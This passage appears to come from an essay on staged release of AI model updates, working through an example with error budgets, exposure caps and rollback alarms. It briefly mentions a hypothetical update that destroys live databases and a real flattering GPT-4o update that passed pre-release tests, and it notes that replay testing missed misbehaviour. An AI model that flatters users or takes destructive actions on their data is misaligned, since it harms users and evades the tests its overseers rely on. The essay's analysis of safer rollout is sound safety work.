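In the first stage, treated users average 2.4 unwanted changes and control users average 2.0. The update has therefore made about 2,000 extra unwanted changes, which leaves 18,000 in the budget. Nobody has lost an archive by the end of the four-week wait, and the outside testers have found no serious misuse.

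The company now knows the rate of file changes well enough for the budget formula to allow 33,900 users. It knows much less about the rate of archive losses, which limits the second stage to 22,700. The averages stay the same, the update makes another 9,080 extra changes, and one user loses an archive.

Only 8,920 changes are left for the third stage, and the budget formula becomes the tightest limit. On the third day, a third treated user loses a database, while nobody in the control group has lost one. The treatment group is 14.3% of the users in the test, so W is (1/4)/0.143³, or about 85. The alarm sounds and the company starts a rollback, which takes a day, and a fourth user loses a database before the rollback is complete.

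The exposure cap would have allowed a stage of 50,000 users, who would have lost about three databases a day at the same rate. The treatment group would then have been a third of the users in the test, and the alarm would have needed six losses. Three more losses during the rollback would have brought the total to nine instead of four.

The engineers find that the update sometimes mistakes a live database for a test copy, and they repair the fault. The repaired version might have new faults, so the company discards its favourable evidence about archives and goes back to the original prior. It doesn't restore the budgets. A second archive loss came to light during the wait, so seven more can occur before the tenth exhausts the budget. Four days of the third stage have also used about 3,800 file changes, leaving 5,100. The company expects the repaired version to make 2.4 changes per user but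 raises the standard deviation of that estimate to 0.2. After the outside testers repeat their work, the formula allows 5,000 users.

By then 49,400 people have received the update, and the company has allotted its whole ruin tolerance. Releasing the update to the other 150,000 would need a separate decision and a new budget.

### The price of going slowly

If the update saves each user five minutes a week, 200,000 people lose about 16,700 hours for every week they go without it. Twelve of the 15 weeks before the fourth stage are waiting periods. With a daily check for missing archives, the fourth stage could start in about week four, plus repair time.

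A slow rollout isn't always safer. Xu and colleagues compare two ways of testing a feature that lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses more revenue than testing it on 50% for two days, and still doesn't reveal the loss. Waiting makes sense when some outcomes take time to appear, but not when a stage has too few users to detect the effect.

Selected access also makes some people wait longer than others. The security firms in the example get a tool for finding attacks months before a small hospital that may be a target. The firms' experience with the tool is also weaker evidence about everyone else.

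Competition pushes companies to widen access early. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace the imagined update would be out of date before its fourth stage. A company under this pressure can shorten the waiting period, raise the cap or choose a more optimistic prior, and still claim to follow the rule. Fixing these inputs before the first stage, and requiring an outside board to approve any change, would at least make any loosening of the rule visible. The company would still bear the commercial cost of a slower release unless its competitors had to accept similar limits.

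### Whether good testing makes stages unnecessary

Some sceptics think staging is almost unnecessary for a developer that tests for dangerous abilities with a wide safety margin, makes its safeguards hard to evade, and monitors use closely enough to stop misuse. They also argue that most new models improve only modestly on their predecessors, so releasing them gradually adds little protection.

This is a good argument for some releases. If a fault shows up in 11 seconds and the company can reverse the release at once, a brief test on a small share of users is enough. If even one case of a failure would be too many, small stages add almost no evidence anyway.

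But the argument depends on tests and monitoring that developers don't yet have. OpenAI's replay of old conversations underestimated one kind of misbehaviour 21-fold, and OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update after it scored well in tests. Monitoring can detect a new fault only after it has affected somebody. If the company in the example had released its update to all 200,000 users, the database fault would have caused about 12 losses a day, including on the day of the rollback. The company would also have had no control group to show that the update was responsible.

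Better forecasts and faster rollbacks justify fewer, larger stages. Once the developer has a record of accurate forecasts, it can account for these improvements in the combined rule by narrowing the prior or raising the exposure cap.
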